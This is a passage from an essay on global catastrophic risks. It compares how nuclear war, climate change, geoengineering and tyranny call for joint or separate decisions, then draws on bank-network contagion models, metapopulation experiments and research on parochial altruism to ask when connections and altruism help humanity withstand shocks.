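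A world government could end wars between states, though a civil war within it might still be nuclear. Countries that can stay out of a nuclear war help make humanity more resilient. Arnscheidt and colleagues expect the cooling after such a war to threaten mass starvation. A neutral country far from the fighting would have the best chance of keeping its institutions intact, if it could grow enough food and didn't depend on the combatants for fuel and fertiliser. Nuclear powers should therefore decide some things jointly, while other countries keep enough independence to avoid being drawn into a war.

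### A warming planet and attempts to cool it

Climate change began as a latent risk, because for many decades people burned coal and oil without knowing that this would warm the planet. Most governments now know and continue anyway, which makes it a commons risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that part of the danger is still latent if the climate is much more sensitive than expected.

Preventing climate change requires joint decisions because emissions from all countries add up. Arnscheidt and colleagues report that 78 companies and states that produce fossil fuels account for more than 70% of all carbon dioxide emitted so far. That number of parties seems manageable for an agreement, but any agreement also has to give the billions of people who buy the fuel something else to use.

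Arnscheidt and colleagues think the worst harm from climate change will probably come through famine, conflict and mass displacement, more than from heat itself. People whose farmland becomes useless may need food from elsewhere, or may need to leave. Closing borders would help against a pandemic but would trap these people. It is also hard to rely on self-interest to deal with climate change, because many of the people who will suffer most are poor or not yet born and have little to offer in return for help.

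Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Research so far consists mainly of computer modelling, according to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, and public opposition has led to the cancellation of some outdoor experiments. Even so, DW reports that Stardust, an Israeli-American company, has raised $60 million from investors. Cynthia Scharf of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, told DW she worries about "private money coming in that's not accountable to anyone".

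Governments could do little within existing law to stop a country that went ahead alone. Centre for Future Generations' *Does international law prevent SAI deployment?* explains that a country can ban flights over its own territory and coastal waters, but more than half of the Earth's surface lies outside any country's airspace. Many American state legislatures considered bills to ban or strictly regulate the technology from 2024 to 2026, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026), but a state ban would not stop flights over the Pacific.

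Rivalry could make matters worse. Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026), a newsletter, summarises an American report that treats solar geoengineering as a national security issue and warns that China might develop it first. The report calls for international governance as well as American leadership, but each country could easily see the other's research as preparation to act alone.

The technology also creates a danger that lasts as long as people use it. Sulphate particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic grounded the aircraft, the planet would warm quickly while people were still dealing with the first disaster. Arnscheidt and colleagues call this a latent risk too, using the phrase more broadly for a danger that present actions create but that takes effect only if conditions change.

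Starting the programme and maintaining it therefore call for different arrangements. Many countries should have to agree before anyone begins, but afterwards the programme should not depend on a single operator. If several countries could each run it independently, they would be unlikely to all fail at once. But each could also start the programme, or change the dose, without the others.

One set of rules with several operators would deal with both problems, if the operators kept to the rules. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) proposes technical foundations for such coordination, including manufactured particles with a traceable origin, which should make it harder to cheat in secret. Three of the paper's four authors work at Stardust, which could profit if governments adopted the idea.

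Altruism cannot replace such rules, because the unilateralist's curse applies here too. A government that cared deeply about people dying in heatwaves abroad might be more tempted to act without permission.

### Tyranny and surprises

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write only about extinction, but their layers can also apply to a permanent global tyranny if e stands for the chance that a tyranny becomes permanent. Prevention then means stopping any one group from gaining unchecked power. Response means having neighbours who can resist a tyranny and shelter people who flee. Resilience means having somewhere the tyranny does not control, or a way to restore freedom once it controls everything. All three are easier with separate governments.

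*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) similarly argues that having many centres of authority, with different kinds of institution, is the strongest structural protection against correlated failure. It adds that people inside a decaying institution have trouble detecting the decay. Outsiders may notice sooner, and citizens can learn from them if the two societies stay in contact. Many East Germans, for instance, could see on West German television how people lived in the West. Separate governments and fairly open connections work well together here. Self-interest gives rulers a reason to resist conquest, but helping foreigners who already live under a tyranny often takes altruism.

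Nobody can write specific rules for an unforeseen harmful technology. But scientists can search systematically for new dangers, and governments can make sure warnings reach someone with the power to act. Whether it helps to have separate governments depends largely on where the harm falls.

Thalidomide shows how having separate national regulators can protect people. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed the drug around 1960, often for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence. A single regulator for the whole world might have been as cautious as Kelsey, but most regulators at the time were not.

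Kelsey could protect Americans from the drug because it harmed the babies of women who took it. A physics experiment that destroyed the planet would kill Americans even if another country ran it, so experiments that carry this risk call for a joint decision.

### The risks side by side

| Risk | Classes (origin; scaling; endgame) | Decisions | Connection | Is self-interest enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
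| Asteroid impact | Natural; large; habitat | Joint planning, but no veto over an urgent mission | Shared observations; separation does little | Mostly, if a capable country is at risk |
| Supervolcano | Natural; large; habitat | Joint plans for food | Factories and routes spread out | For a country's own stores; feeding poorer countries may take altruism |
| Natural pandemic | Natural; cascading; vector | Joint reporting and response | Open for information, able to close for travel; some isolated communities | Mostly |
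| Engineered pathogen | Accident or malicious; cascading; vector or agency | Joint rules for every laboratory | As for a natural pandemic, with many scattered refuges | For most governments; neither motive will stop a determined attacker |
| Nuclear war | Accident or conflict; leverage; habitat or capability | Joint safeguards among nuclear powers; independent neutral countries | Direct lines between rivals; neutral countries able to supply themselves | Often, but it fails if leaders make mistakes |
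| Climate change | Latent, now commons; cascading; habitat or capability | Joint limits on emissions | Open for technology, aid and migration | Partly; poor and future people depend on altruism |
| Solar geoengineering | Unseen, accident or conflict; leverage; habitat | Joint decision to start; several operators | Shared measurements; operators that can work independently | No, and altruism doesn't replace joint rules |
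| Global tyranny | Outside the scheme, but closest to a capability risk | Separate governments | Open enough for people to leave and compare | Largely for resisting conquest; less for helping foreigners |
| Unforeseen technology | Unseen or latent; any; any | Separate if only users suffer; joint if one user can harm everyone | Shared warnings; some people who do without it | Often not, because caution can cost more than it earns |

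The best arrangement of decisions and connections varies greatly from one risk to another, but no row of the table gives a strong reason to care less about foreigners, although geoengineering gives altruists a reason to ask before they act. The puzzled reader of Fabiano and Caleiro wondered if the nature of the risk determines whether we want global altruism. The nature of the risk mostly determines how much humanity needs altruism and which kinds of unity should accompany it.

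### Problems with sorting

Many risks belong to several classes, so a government cannot choose a policy from a risk's class alone. A laboratory accident and a terrorist attack could release the same germ, and a country has to prepare for both without knowing which is more likely. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* instead groups disasters by the vital systems they damage, how they spread, and why people fail to prevent them. Someone who sorts by damaged systems might group an asteroid with a nuclear winter because both would ruin harvests, and would invest in food before asking how the disaster began.

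In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas object to concentrating on disasters that could kill everyone at once. They think slow or indirect routes to extinction are just as deadly and may be more likely. A society might lose trust in its government, then the ability to maintain power stations, and finally the ability to cope with an ordinary epidemic. The table would list that epidemic under natural pandemics, although the society could have survived it a century earlier.

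The formula p = c · g · e is always correct for a single risk, because g and e are conditional on the earlier defences having failed. But a policy aimed at one factor can change the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment, though they left such interactions out of their analysis. They also note that global coordination can increase risk as well as reduce it, because closer interdependence can make widespread failures more likely if people manage it badly.

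One disaster can also weaken the defences against another, an effect that calculating each risk separately would miss. In 1977 a bomb at an airport in the Canary Islands forced airliners to divert to Tenerife. The airport there became so crowded that some planes had to taxi along the runway, and two collided in fog, killing 583 people. Similarly, a regional war could leave most of the world unharmed but make governments too suspicious to share information about the next pandemic.

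Unknown risks are even harder to sort. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated the safety of a new refrigerant, a CFC, by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Anyone classifying hazards at the time might well have counted it as a solution to the problem of poisonous refrigerants. Governments eventually needed a worldwide agreement to protect the ozone layer from CFCs.

Beard and Hobson prefer preparing for a wide range of disasters. They suspect that people want to know exactly which disaster is coming because they have grown up with the story of Noah, who was saved by advance warning of a flood. A community with stored food, varied crops and people who can repair their own machines is better off in many disasters. Such preparations do little against a permanent tyranny, which might confiscate the food.

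Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that humanity has to face all the risks with the same institutions. A country cannot belong to a world government while nuclear war is the greatest danger and then leave when that government becomes oppressive. Jebari and Adler avoid this problem by expecting a world system of governance to reduce risks from biology, new technology and nature together. But a system that reduces each of these risks can still be a poor choice if it adds a large risk of its own.

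Extending the earlier example shows how this might happen. Suppose that extinction through nuclear war has a c of 0.1, a g of 0.5 and an e of 0.01, so p is 0.0005. Adding the engineered pandemic's 0.0003 gives a total of about 0.0008. Suppose also that a world government reduces the c of nuclear war to 0.02, and so its p to 0.0001.

If the world also becomes closely connected, the pandemic risk rises to 0.00075 and the total to 0.00085, slightly worse than before. If isolated communities remain, the pandemic risk falls to 0.00015 and the total to 0.00025. World government combined with isolated communities lowers the total risk by 0.00055. But if it also creates a chance of permanent global tyranny greater than 0.00055, and such tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the world would be safer without it.

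Governments can get some of the benefits of unity from bodies that each do one job. The World Health Organization helped to eradicate smallpox without an army, and the treaty on CFCs did not require its members to agree about anything else. This is the most practical form of the fourth view, because a body that only tracks asteroids has little opportunity to oppress anyone. Preventing engineered pandemics this way may be harder. An inspectorate that could enter every laboratory in the world without the local government's consent would need powers that a tyrant could later abuse.

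## When connections between groups absorb a shock and when they spread it

Connections between groups can also keep people alive, although the pandemic example assumed that a closely connected world would leave fewer survivors. People in a valley whose harvest fails can live on grain from the next valley if a road connects the two, but the same road can bring the plague. People who want humanity united tend to think about the help that connections bring, while those who want it divided tend to think about the harm they spread.

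Economists have worked out how the two effects compare for banks that lend to each other. Ecologists have tested them on plants, insects and water fleas.

### Ten banks and a shock

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) found in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* that links between banks can make them safer or spread trouble among them, depending on the size of the shock. The economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale had argued in 2000 that links make banks safer, because more creditors share the losses when one bank fails. Others replied that every extra link gives trouble another way to spread.

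The model has n banks. Each earns a return of a on an investment and owes v to outside creditors, such as depositors, so it normally has a − v to spare. Each also owes other banks a total of y, and they owe it the same amount, so these debts cancel out as long as everyone pays. A shock reduces one bank's return by ε. A bank that can't pay everyone fails. It pays its outside creditors first and divides anything left among the banks it owes, which may then be unable to pay their own debts.

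Between them, the banks have n times a − v to spare, and this is the threshold at which the system changes its behaviour:

ε* = n(a − v).

Suppose there are ten banks with a = 13 and v = 12. Each has 1 to spare, so the threshold is 10. Each bank owes 2 to each of the other nine, or 18 in total.

A shock of 6 leaves one bank with a return of 7. It collects 18 from the others, pays its depositors 12, and has 13 left to cover debts of 18. It fails, and the other nine lose 5 in total, or about 0.56 each. Each can spare 1, so they all survive.

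A shock of 12 leaves the bank with a return of only 1. Even if the other nine paid it in full, they would lose 11 in total, or about 1.22 each. They can't afford that, so they fail too, and pay less to each other and to the first bank. Once payments settle, the first bank pays the other banks nothing, and each of the others pays 9 of the 18 it owes. All ten have failed, although the shock was only 2 more than they could jointly spare.

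Other ways of linking the same banks give different results.

| How the banks are linked | Shock of 6 | Shock of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Each owes all the others equally | 1 fails; depositors lose nothing | 10 fail; depositors lose 2 |
| Each owes everything to the next bank in a ring | 5 fail; depositors lose nothing | 10 fail; depositors lose 2 |
| Two separate clusters of five | 5 fail; depositors lose 1 | 5 fail; depositors lose 7 |
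| No debts between banks | 1 fails; depositors lose 5 | 1 fails; depositors lose 11 |

The ring does badly because the whole loss falls on one neighbour, which absorbs 1 and passes on the rest. The clusters do worse than full connection against the small shock but much better against the large one, partly because depositors at the bank that suffered the shock bear more of the loss.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare networks in which the banks owe each other a lot, which in this example means more than 9 each. The row without debts follows from the same rules. When banks owe each other nothing, no more than one of them fails. So the links in this model don't save any bank from failing, but they do protect the unlucky bank's depositors by putting the other banks at risk. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that increasing all the debts by the same factor never makes the system safer.

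The clusters don't have to be completely separate. If the banks in one cluster owed a bank in the other no more than 1 in total, that bank could lose all of it and still pay its debts. Several shocks at once lower the threshold. If two of the ten banks each suffered a shock of 6, the fully connected network would collapse just as it does after one shock of 12.

Sharing losses more evenly doesn't always help, even when the shock is small. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which a failing bank owes the same amount to two neighbours, and both only just fail. If it had owed slightly more to one of them, the other would have survived.

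Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England suggested in 2009 that highly connected financial systems are "robust-yet-fragile". They can absorb small shocks for decades, but their good record is very weak evidence of what a large shock would do. That is worrying because an existential catastrophe is by definition a very large shock.

### Rescue and synchrony

Ecologists call a set of local populations linked by migration a metapopulation. Frogs in neighbouring ponds form a metapopulation if some of them move between ponds. Newcomers can top up a dwindling population before it dies out, which is called the rescue effect. *Empirical Evidence for the Rescue Effect from a Natural Microcosm* traces the idea to a proposal Brown and Kodric-Brown made almost 50 years ago. Newcomers can also restart a population that has already died out.

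But migration also tends to make populations rise and fall together, which is called synchrony. If every pond has a bad year at the same time, none has spare frogs to replenish the others.

Wang, Haegeman and Loreau (2015), in *Dispersal and metapopulation stability*, compared the benefit of migration with its harm. They measured a population's fluctuation as its variance divided by the square of its average size. The fluctuation of the whole metapopulation is then the local fluctuation multiplied by the synchrony, which is 1 if all the populations rise and fall together and lower if they don't.

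Imagine two identical islands with independent weather. With one plausible set of values for growth and weather, the result without migration is

0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025.

If animals then begin to move between the islands at a moderate rate, each island becomes steadier, but the two become more alike:

0.0375 × 2/3 = 0.025.

Local fluctuation has fallen by a quarter, synchrony has risen by a third, and the total fluctuates as much as before. Wang and colleagues show that this is true for any number of identical places and any migration rate, provided that the fluctuations are moderate. The total fluctuation does depend on whether the places share the same weather. Ten islands with independent weather fluctuate a tenth as much in total as one island would. If the correlation between their weather is just 0.2, they fluctuate 28% as much.

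The two effects no longer cancel out when the places differ greatly. For example, if animals migrate from one island to another but never back, most of them end up on the second island, and the total population usually becomes less steady. When the islands' populations grow at different speeds, migration in both directions tends to make the total steadier.

Acemoglu and colleagues mention a similar result for industries that supply one another. If gains and losses pass along the links proportionally, a ring is as stable as any other regular network. Banks are different because a bank that falls slightly short of what it owes fails completely. Wang and colleagues leave out this kind of complete failure because they study fluctuations around a healthy level, not extinction. If every animal on an island dies, the island will stay empty without migration, however steady its population used to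 be.

Zelnik, Arnoldi and Loreau (2019) consider larger disasters in *The three regimes of spatial recovery*. When animals move slowly and damaged places recover fast, each place recovers by itself. When movement is somewhat faster, animals from the healthy places refill the damaged ones. When movement is very fast compared with recovery, the damage spreads everywhere before anything can grow back. This happens more easily in a smaller region. In their model, making animals spread four times as fast has the same effect as halving the length of the region.

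Spreading a loss can be an advantage. Zelnik and colleagues compare a disaster that kills everything in 40% of a region with one that kills 40% of the population everywhere. The number of deaths is the same, but the region recovers much sooner from the second disaster, because populations in their model grow back quickly from moderate losses and very slowly from almost nothing. This is the best argument for pooling losses. However, the model assumes that the population always recovers eventually, so it can't represent a loss that becomes fatal when everyone shares it.

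### Plants, flies and water fleas

Jane Molofsky of the University of Vermont tested how migration affects extinction in Pennsylvania bittercress, a small weed whose seed pods burst and fling their seeds. She grew sets of pots under lights in a basement, varied the distance between pots, and tracked which sets died out over three years and 16 generations.

*Extinction Dynamics in Experimental Metapopulations* (Molofsky and Ferdy, 2005) reports that plant populations in connected pots lasted longer than isolated ones. The risk of extinction rose sharply once the pots were more than a certain distance apart, but the most closely connected populations did not last longest. Simulations suggested that very high migration would make the populations in all the pots boom and crash together. University of Vermont's *Weed Surprises Scientists Studying Population Extinction* (2005) quotes Molofsky comparing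 the result to Goldilocks. However, the right amount of migration would be hard to find for any natural population, according to the original paper.

Dey and Joshi (2006) found a similar pattern in fruit flies in *Stability via asynchrony in Drosophila metapopulations with low migration rates*. Each metapopulation had nine groups of flies that exchanged migrants with their neighbours. Dey (2007) reports in *Experimental and Theoretical Investigation of the Dynamics and Stability of Single Populations* that a migration rate of 10% made neighbouring groups grow and shrink at different times, which kept the total number of flies fairly steady. A rate of 30% made them grow and shrink together, so the total became unstable. The average number of flies was about the same at both rates.

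With low migration, the total population was more stable but the individual groups were less stable. *Stabilizing Spatially-Structured Populations through Adaptive Limiter Control* explains that a crash in one group then tends to coincide with a boom in another. This steadies the total, but flies in the crashing group benefit little from the boom elsewhere.

Two other ecologists, Ranta and Kaitala, were surprised that the groups had fallen out of step and suggested that chance might be responsible. Dey and Joshi's reply, *Response to comment on "Stability via asynchrony in Drosophila metapopulations"* (2006), points out that chance in that model could just as well have put the groups in step. Dey's later simulations also suggest that groups are very likely to fall out of step at intermediate rates of migration, but migration steadied the groups as a whole only when it was very frequent.

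In *Local Perturbations Do Not Affect Stability of Laboratory Fruitfly Metapopulations* (Dey and Joshi, 2007), adding flies to the same group in every generation made that group steadier but did little for the others, and the metapopulation as a whole fluctuated as much as before.

In *Population extinctions can increase metapopulation persistence*, Fox and colleagues (2017) kept single-celled predators and their prey in linked containers, where the numbers of both rose and fell in cycles. When many organisms moved between containers, the cycles synchronised and every population could die out at once. Deliberately wiping out some populations helped the rest persist, because it broke up the synchrony and left populations elsewhere to recolonise the empty containers. Fox and colleagues call this the "spatial hydra effect", after the monster that grew two heads whenever it lost one.

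Nobody would recommend this as a policy for nations, but there are much gentler ways to keep groups out of sync. After the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, for example, the obvious precaution was to send updates to a few computers before the rest.

Not every experiment found that synchrony was dangerous. Griffen and Drake (2009), in *Environment, but not migration rate, influences extinction risk in experimental metapopulations*, varied migration between groups of water fleas. More migration made the groups more synchronised, but synchrony had no detectable effect on how long the fleas survived. Some tanks accidentally received more light than others, and this affected survival more. Populations in the brighter tanks were larger and fluctuated less, and larger, steadier populations lasted longer.

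In a later experiment with 60 thin plastic tanks, Drake and Griffen (2013), in *Experimental demonstration of accelerated extinction in source-sink metapopulations*, divided some tanks into two or four chambers joined by small holes. Each day about 23% of the young fleas and 3% of the small adults moved to the next chamber. Every tank received the same amount of food. When the chambers shared the food equally, fleas lasted longer in tanks with two chambers than in those with one or four. When only some chambers received food, the fleas died out sooner. Tanks with two chambers might have had a small advantage over those with one because each chamber started with five fleas, giving them ten instead of five, although earlier work suggested that the starting number didn't matter once there were five.

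Govindan and Swihart (2012), in *Experimental Beetle Metapopulations Respond Positively to Dynamic Landscapes and Reduced Connectivity*, compared strong links, weak links and no links between groups of flour beetles. Each box had two small dishes of flour and two of sugar, where the beetles could live but not breed. The strong links had lower exit holes, which let nearly six times as many beetles leave a dish. Beetles that couldn't move between dishes died out quickly. When beetles could move and the dishes stayed the same, an empty dish had a 31% chance of regaining beetles in any three-week period with strong links, compared with 12% with weak ones.

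Yet the weakly linked boxes had more adult beetles overall. Adult flour beetles eat young ones that are turning into adults. When Govindan and Swihart kept swapping the flour and sugar, weak links gave some of the young a refuge from the adults.

*Corridor quality buffers extinction under extreme droughts in experimental metapopulations* reports an experiment on springtails, tiny insect-like animals, in sets of four patches joined by corridors. Better corridors gave some protection against extinction, even in extreme droughts. In the bank model, by contrast, close links are worst when the shock is large, because a bank's losses spread through its debts. Corridors don't spread drought, and a link that carries only help is useful however severe the disaster is.

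Completely isolated groups did badly in both experiments that included them, and the results from the plants, the flies and one of the water flea experiments favoured an intermediate level of connection. It is less clear how much of this holds outside a laboratory. *A review of extinction in experimental populations* also reports that too much migration raises the risk of extinction, but it cautions that laboratory results often conflict with field studies.

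### From flies to countries

Group size limits the comparison between beetles and people, because bad luck can wipe out a box of two dozen beetles but not a country of fifty million. Rescue therefore matters less for the survival of nations than for that of small communities, including the refuges that supporters of division want to rely on. A refuge that isolation protects from a plague elsewhere can still die out if it loses its only doctor. The Norse settlements in Greenland, which never had more than a few thousand people, disappeared in the fifteenth century after ships from Norway had become rare, though historians disagree about how much the isolation contributed.

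Unlike flies, people can see a shock coming, choose their links in advance and change them later, as countries do when they close and reopen their borders. Ideally, groups would stay connected while shocks are small and separate before a large one arrives. In the ten-bank example, all the banks would be connected for shocks below 10 and split into clusters for shocks above it. But somebody has to judge the size of the shock in time, and Acemoglu and colleagues warn that rules designed for small shocks may backfire in large ones.

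Acting on foresight can also do harm. In September 2007, news that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency support led its customers to withdraw about £1 billion in a single day. Each customer acted sensibly, but together they made the bank's position much worse. The model leaves out such bank runs, as well as the forced sales that lower the value of other banks' assets. Nations can act similarly, for example by banning food exports because they expect their neighbours to do so.

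People also don't necessarily choose good links. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues let the banks decide whom to lend to. With two or three banks, the network was efficient if lenders could base their interest rates on a borrower's own lending. With more than three, it could be too risky, because a borrower had no reason to consider the risk to its creditors' creditors. Similarly, a country that buys all its medicine from one cheap supplier may ignore the danger to a third country that depends on it.

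Outside help can stop a collapse once it has begun. After the shock of 12, a gift of slightly more than 2 to the bank that was hit would bring the loss below the threshold and save the other nine. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such rescues can work, but say banks may take more risks if they expect to be rescued.

Generosity can also replace the debts between banks. Suppose that the ten banks owe each other nothing, but the healthy ones will give away whatever they can spare. After a shock of 6, the bank that was hit is 5 short of what it owes its depositors. The other nine give it about 0.56 each, and no bank fails. After a shock of 12, it is 11 short, and the others can give only 9 in total. The bank fails and its depositors lose 2, as they did when the banks were fully connected. But this time the other nine survive, because donors, unlike creditors, can limit their losses to what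 they can spare.

In this example, the banks do better if they care about one another but are not closely connected than they do under any of the arrangements in the table. The weakness is that this relies on gifts, which are not binding as debts are, so nine selfish banks would give nothing. They might agree beforehand to insure one another up to a limit, since none knows which will need help, but a bank sure of its own safety would have no selfish reason to sign.

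## Whether altruism can become global without an enemy

The banks that gave away what they could spare withstood a large shock better than the banks tied together by debt, but only because they cared about one another. People often give this way within a family or a village. Whether they could do so for all of humanity depends partly on how altruism arose, and one influential theory holds that it arose through war.

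Charles Darwin suspected that war had made people loyal to their groups. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the economists Choi and Bowles (2007) worked out how this could have happened. They found that altruism and hostility to neighbours could each survive if the other was present. Natural selection should eliminate either trait alone, because altruists give something up to help others, and hostile people lose their neighbours' trade and help in a drought.

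### Traders and warriors

Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of 26 adults. Each adult is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Altruists give up some of their own resources to provide something their whole group shares, such as food for people who have had bad luck. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant neighbours.

In the table, contributing costs 1, a is the share of altruists in a person's own group, and t is the share of tolerant people in the neighbouring group.

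| Type | Nickname | Contributes? | Fights? | Payoff in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Warrior | Yes | Yes | 2a − 1 |
| Tolerant altruist | Philanthropist | Yes | No | 2a − 1 + 2.6t |
| Parochial non-altruist | Bully | No | No | 2a |
| Tolerant non-altruist | Trader | No | No | 2a + 2.6t |

Everyone would do best in a world of philanthropists. Each would earn 2 − 1 + 2.6 = 3.6, compared with 2.6 in a world of traders and 1 in a world of warriors too evenly matched to fight. But anyone who stopped contributing would save 1 and lose only 2/26, or about 0.08, of the shared benefit. Traders would therefore spread within every group even without warriors.

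In each generation, every group meets another. The meeting is more likely to be hostile if either group has many parochial members. Evenly matched groups avoid fighting, so the chance that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of warriors.

Suppose that warriors make up 60% of one group and 40% of another, and that everyone else is tolerant. The chance of a hostile meeting is

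1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, or 76%,

and a hostile meeting leads to war 20% of the time. The stronger group then has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. On both sides, 14% of the warriors die. If the stronger group wins, it kills half of the surviving losers and its own children take their places. If the gap between the groups were 40 percentage points instead of 20, it would kill all of them.

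*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, by Choi and Bowles, describes a simulation that starts with a population made up entirely of traders and runs for 50,000 generations. The population spends most of that time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruistic, about 15% are parochial, and only 4% are warriors. In the warlike state, altruism and parochialism each reach about 85%, two-thirds of people are warriors, and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. The population can switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and it sometimes switches back.

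A warrior would leave more children by becoming tolerant or selfish. Warriors still persist because the groups that win wars have many of them, so most of the benefits of victory go to other warriors. According to a commentary quoted by Bownds, war in only 10 to 20% of encounters is enough to keep warriors common.

The simulated population therefore becomes either generous and warlike or peaceful and selfish. Philanthropists, the only global altruists among the four types, never become common.

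### How much the model proves

Nobody knows how often ancient people fought. In the model's warlike state, 3.6% of the population die in war each generation, less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles take from archaeology and studies of foragers. Their estimate could therefore be much too high without undermining the theory. But the evidence for their estimate is thin. At Nataruk in Kenya, attackers killed a band of foragers about 10,000 years ago, and a few such sites cannot show what was normal over the previous hundred thousand years. Recent foragers may also be a poor guide, because many have lived alongside farmers, traders and colonial armies.

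The model also leaves out other ways for altruism to spread. Choi and Bowles fix the size of each group, so a generous group can grow only by conquest. They did this to isolate the role of war, but it makes it unusually hard for altruism to spread. We can therefore infer little from the philanthropists' failure about a world where generous groups prosper and attract newcomers, or where people prefer to deal with those with good reputations. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a review of the evidence from our close relatives, notes two rival explanations for human cooperation, which are that people needed each other's help to raise children and to find food.

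Choi and Bowles acknowledge that they have no evidence that genes for parochial altruism exist. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025) that most scholars now find the genetic version of the theory implausible. A cultural version, in which people learn these attitudes over a lifetime or a few generations, is still possible. That would be better news for global altruism, because people can change what they teach their children much faster than their genes.

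Even under its own assumptions, the model gives less pessimistic results for large societies than for small bands. Warriors become rarer when groups are bigger or more people migrate, because the groups then differ less from one another. Modern countries have millions of members, but Choi and Bowles caution that their model would have to include cultural learning before anyone could apply it to the present.

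### Favouring one's own without hating others

Böhm and colleagues describe a person's attitudes with the formula

u = x + αxᵢ + γxₒ,

where x is the person's own gain, xᵢ is the gain of someone in the same group, and xₒ is the gain of an outsider. A person with an α of 0.5 and a γ of 0.2 favours their own group but would still pay 1 to give an outsider anything more than 5. Hatred begins only when γ is below zero.

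The difference matters in the earlier example of ten parties, each deciding whether to pay 5 to give everyone 1. When they belonged to two camps of five and cared only about their own camp, α had to be greater than 1. If they also care about the other camp, each pays when

1 + 4α + 5γ > 5.

People who care almost twice as much about their own side (α = 0.6) as about the other side (γ = 0.35) still care enough to supply a global public good.

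Böhm and colleagues measured these attitudes by asking 1,121 people in five studies to divide money. The most common combination, at 43% of all measurements, was to be generous and treat both groups alike. These people resemble the philanthropists who hardly exist in the simulation. In four of the studies, more altruistic people also tended to favour their own group less, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. Being fair is easier with a few euros than in a famine, but these results are the opposite of what one would expect if love of one's own group usually came with hatred of others.

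Altruism can make a conflict worse. In one study, 193 supporters of two rival German football clubs could keep their money or spend it on something that helped their own side and hurt the other. The fans who spent most tended to be both more altruistic and more parochial. In the next study, 425 American Democrats and Republicans could also help their own side without hurting the other, and those who were altruistic but not very parochial tended to do so. Altruists may be much less likely to do harm when they have a harmless way to help.

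The best evidence for the old theory comes from the Nyangatom, a small society in Ethiopia that has deadly conflicts with its neighbours. Of those living near a border, 54% had recently taken part in violence, compared with 16% of those in the interior. The border group was 0.40 standard deviations more generous to other Nyangatom, but no more parochial. Danger from outsiders may well make people kinder to each other, but the study covered only 111 people and could not rule out other differences between the two areas.

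Mild favouritism towards one's own group seems to be nearly universal. Across 212 experiments, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with members of their own group. The gap was 0.19 when one person divided money and 0.42 when the players depended on each other. The gap came from favouring insiders rather than wanting to hurt outsiders.

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, tested whether people favor compatriots in an experiment with 18,411 participants. In each of 12 decisions, participants had ten units of money and could give any amount to a partner, who would receive double. They gave away about 41% on average. They gave more to compatriots than to foreigners or people of unknown nationality, by 0.22 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen gift to a compatriot would be larger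 than a randomly chosen gift to someone else only about 56% of the time.

The gap was positive in all 42 countries and statistically significant in 39. It ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, and neither wealth nor good government explained the differences between countries. It was no larger when people expected their choices to become public, so they weren't just trying to impress their neighbours. People also expected compatriots to give more, which suggests that part of the gap reflects trust more than affection. Romano and colleagues gave players no way to hurt foreigners, so the results can't show how many would have.

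### Whether a connected world cares more

Globalization might make people cling to their own ethnic group, or it might broaden the group they feel they belong to. Cognition and Culture's *The future of human cooperation* quotes these two hypotheses from a 2009 experiment by Nancy Buchan and colleagues in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* describes how each participant divided ten tokens among three envelopes marked "Personal", "Local" and "World". People from more globalized countries put more tokens in the "World" envelope.

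Six countries is a small sample, and the countries differ in many ways besides globalization. The blog post is subtitled "Some minuscule evidence". But if the result is right, it may be harder for humanity to care about everyone while staying loosely connected, because connection may be part of what makes people care.

More recent work on the same six countries suggests that people can care about humanity without neglecting their neighbours. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) found that people who identified with humanity as a whole supported local and national goals no less than global ones.

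### Why groups keep coming back

Fabiano and Caleiro first argue that subgroups would form again even if people managed to abolish them. If a society banned every kind of favouritism but still let people marry, parents would favour their children, relatives would help each other, and favouritism would gradually spread from families to the rest of society. They compare this to water vapour condensing around tiny droplets until it becomes a cloud.

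Suppose a drug makes everyone equally willing to cooperate with everyone else. By chance, some pairs will still work together more often than others. They learn each other's habits and acquire tools or knowledge useful only in that partnership, so staying together becomes more efficient. If the society also bans lasting partnerships, people will still turn to whoever is good at making decisions, and groups will form around these leaders.

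A society determined to prevent this would also have to ban leading and following. Fabiano and Caleiro think people would then become something like an ant colony, a single organism with no real individuals. In their view, preventing doom this way would begin to resemble doom too closely.

They are surely right that people will always prefer some partners to others, but this rules out only a very strict version of global cooperation. Their own goal was a world without strong groups competing aggressively, and two friends who like working together don't threaten that. A subgroup becomes a problem when it draws effort away from something everyone needs or attacks everyone else.

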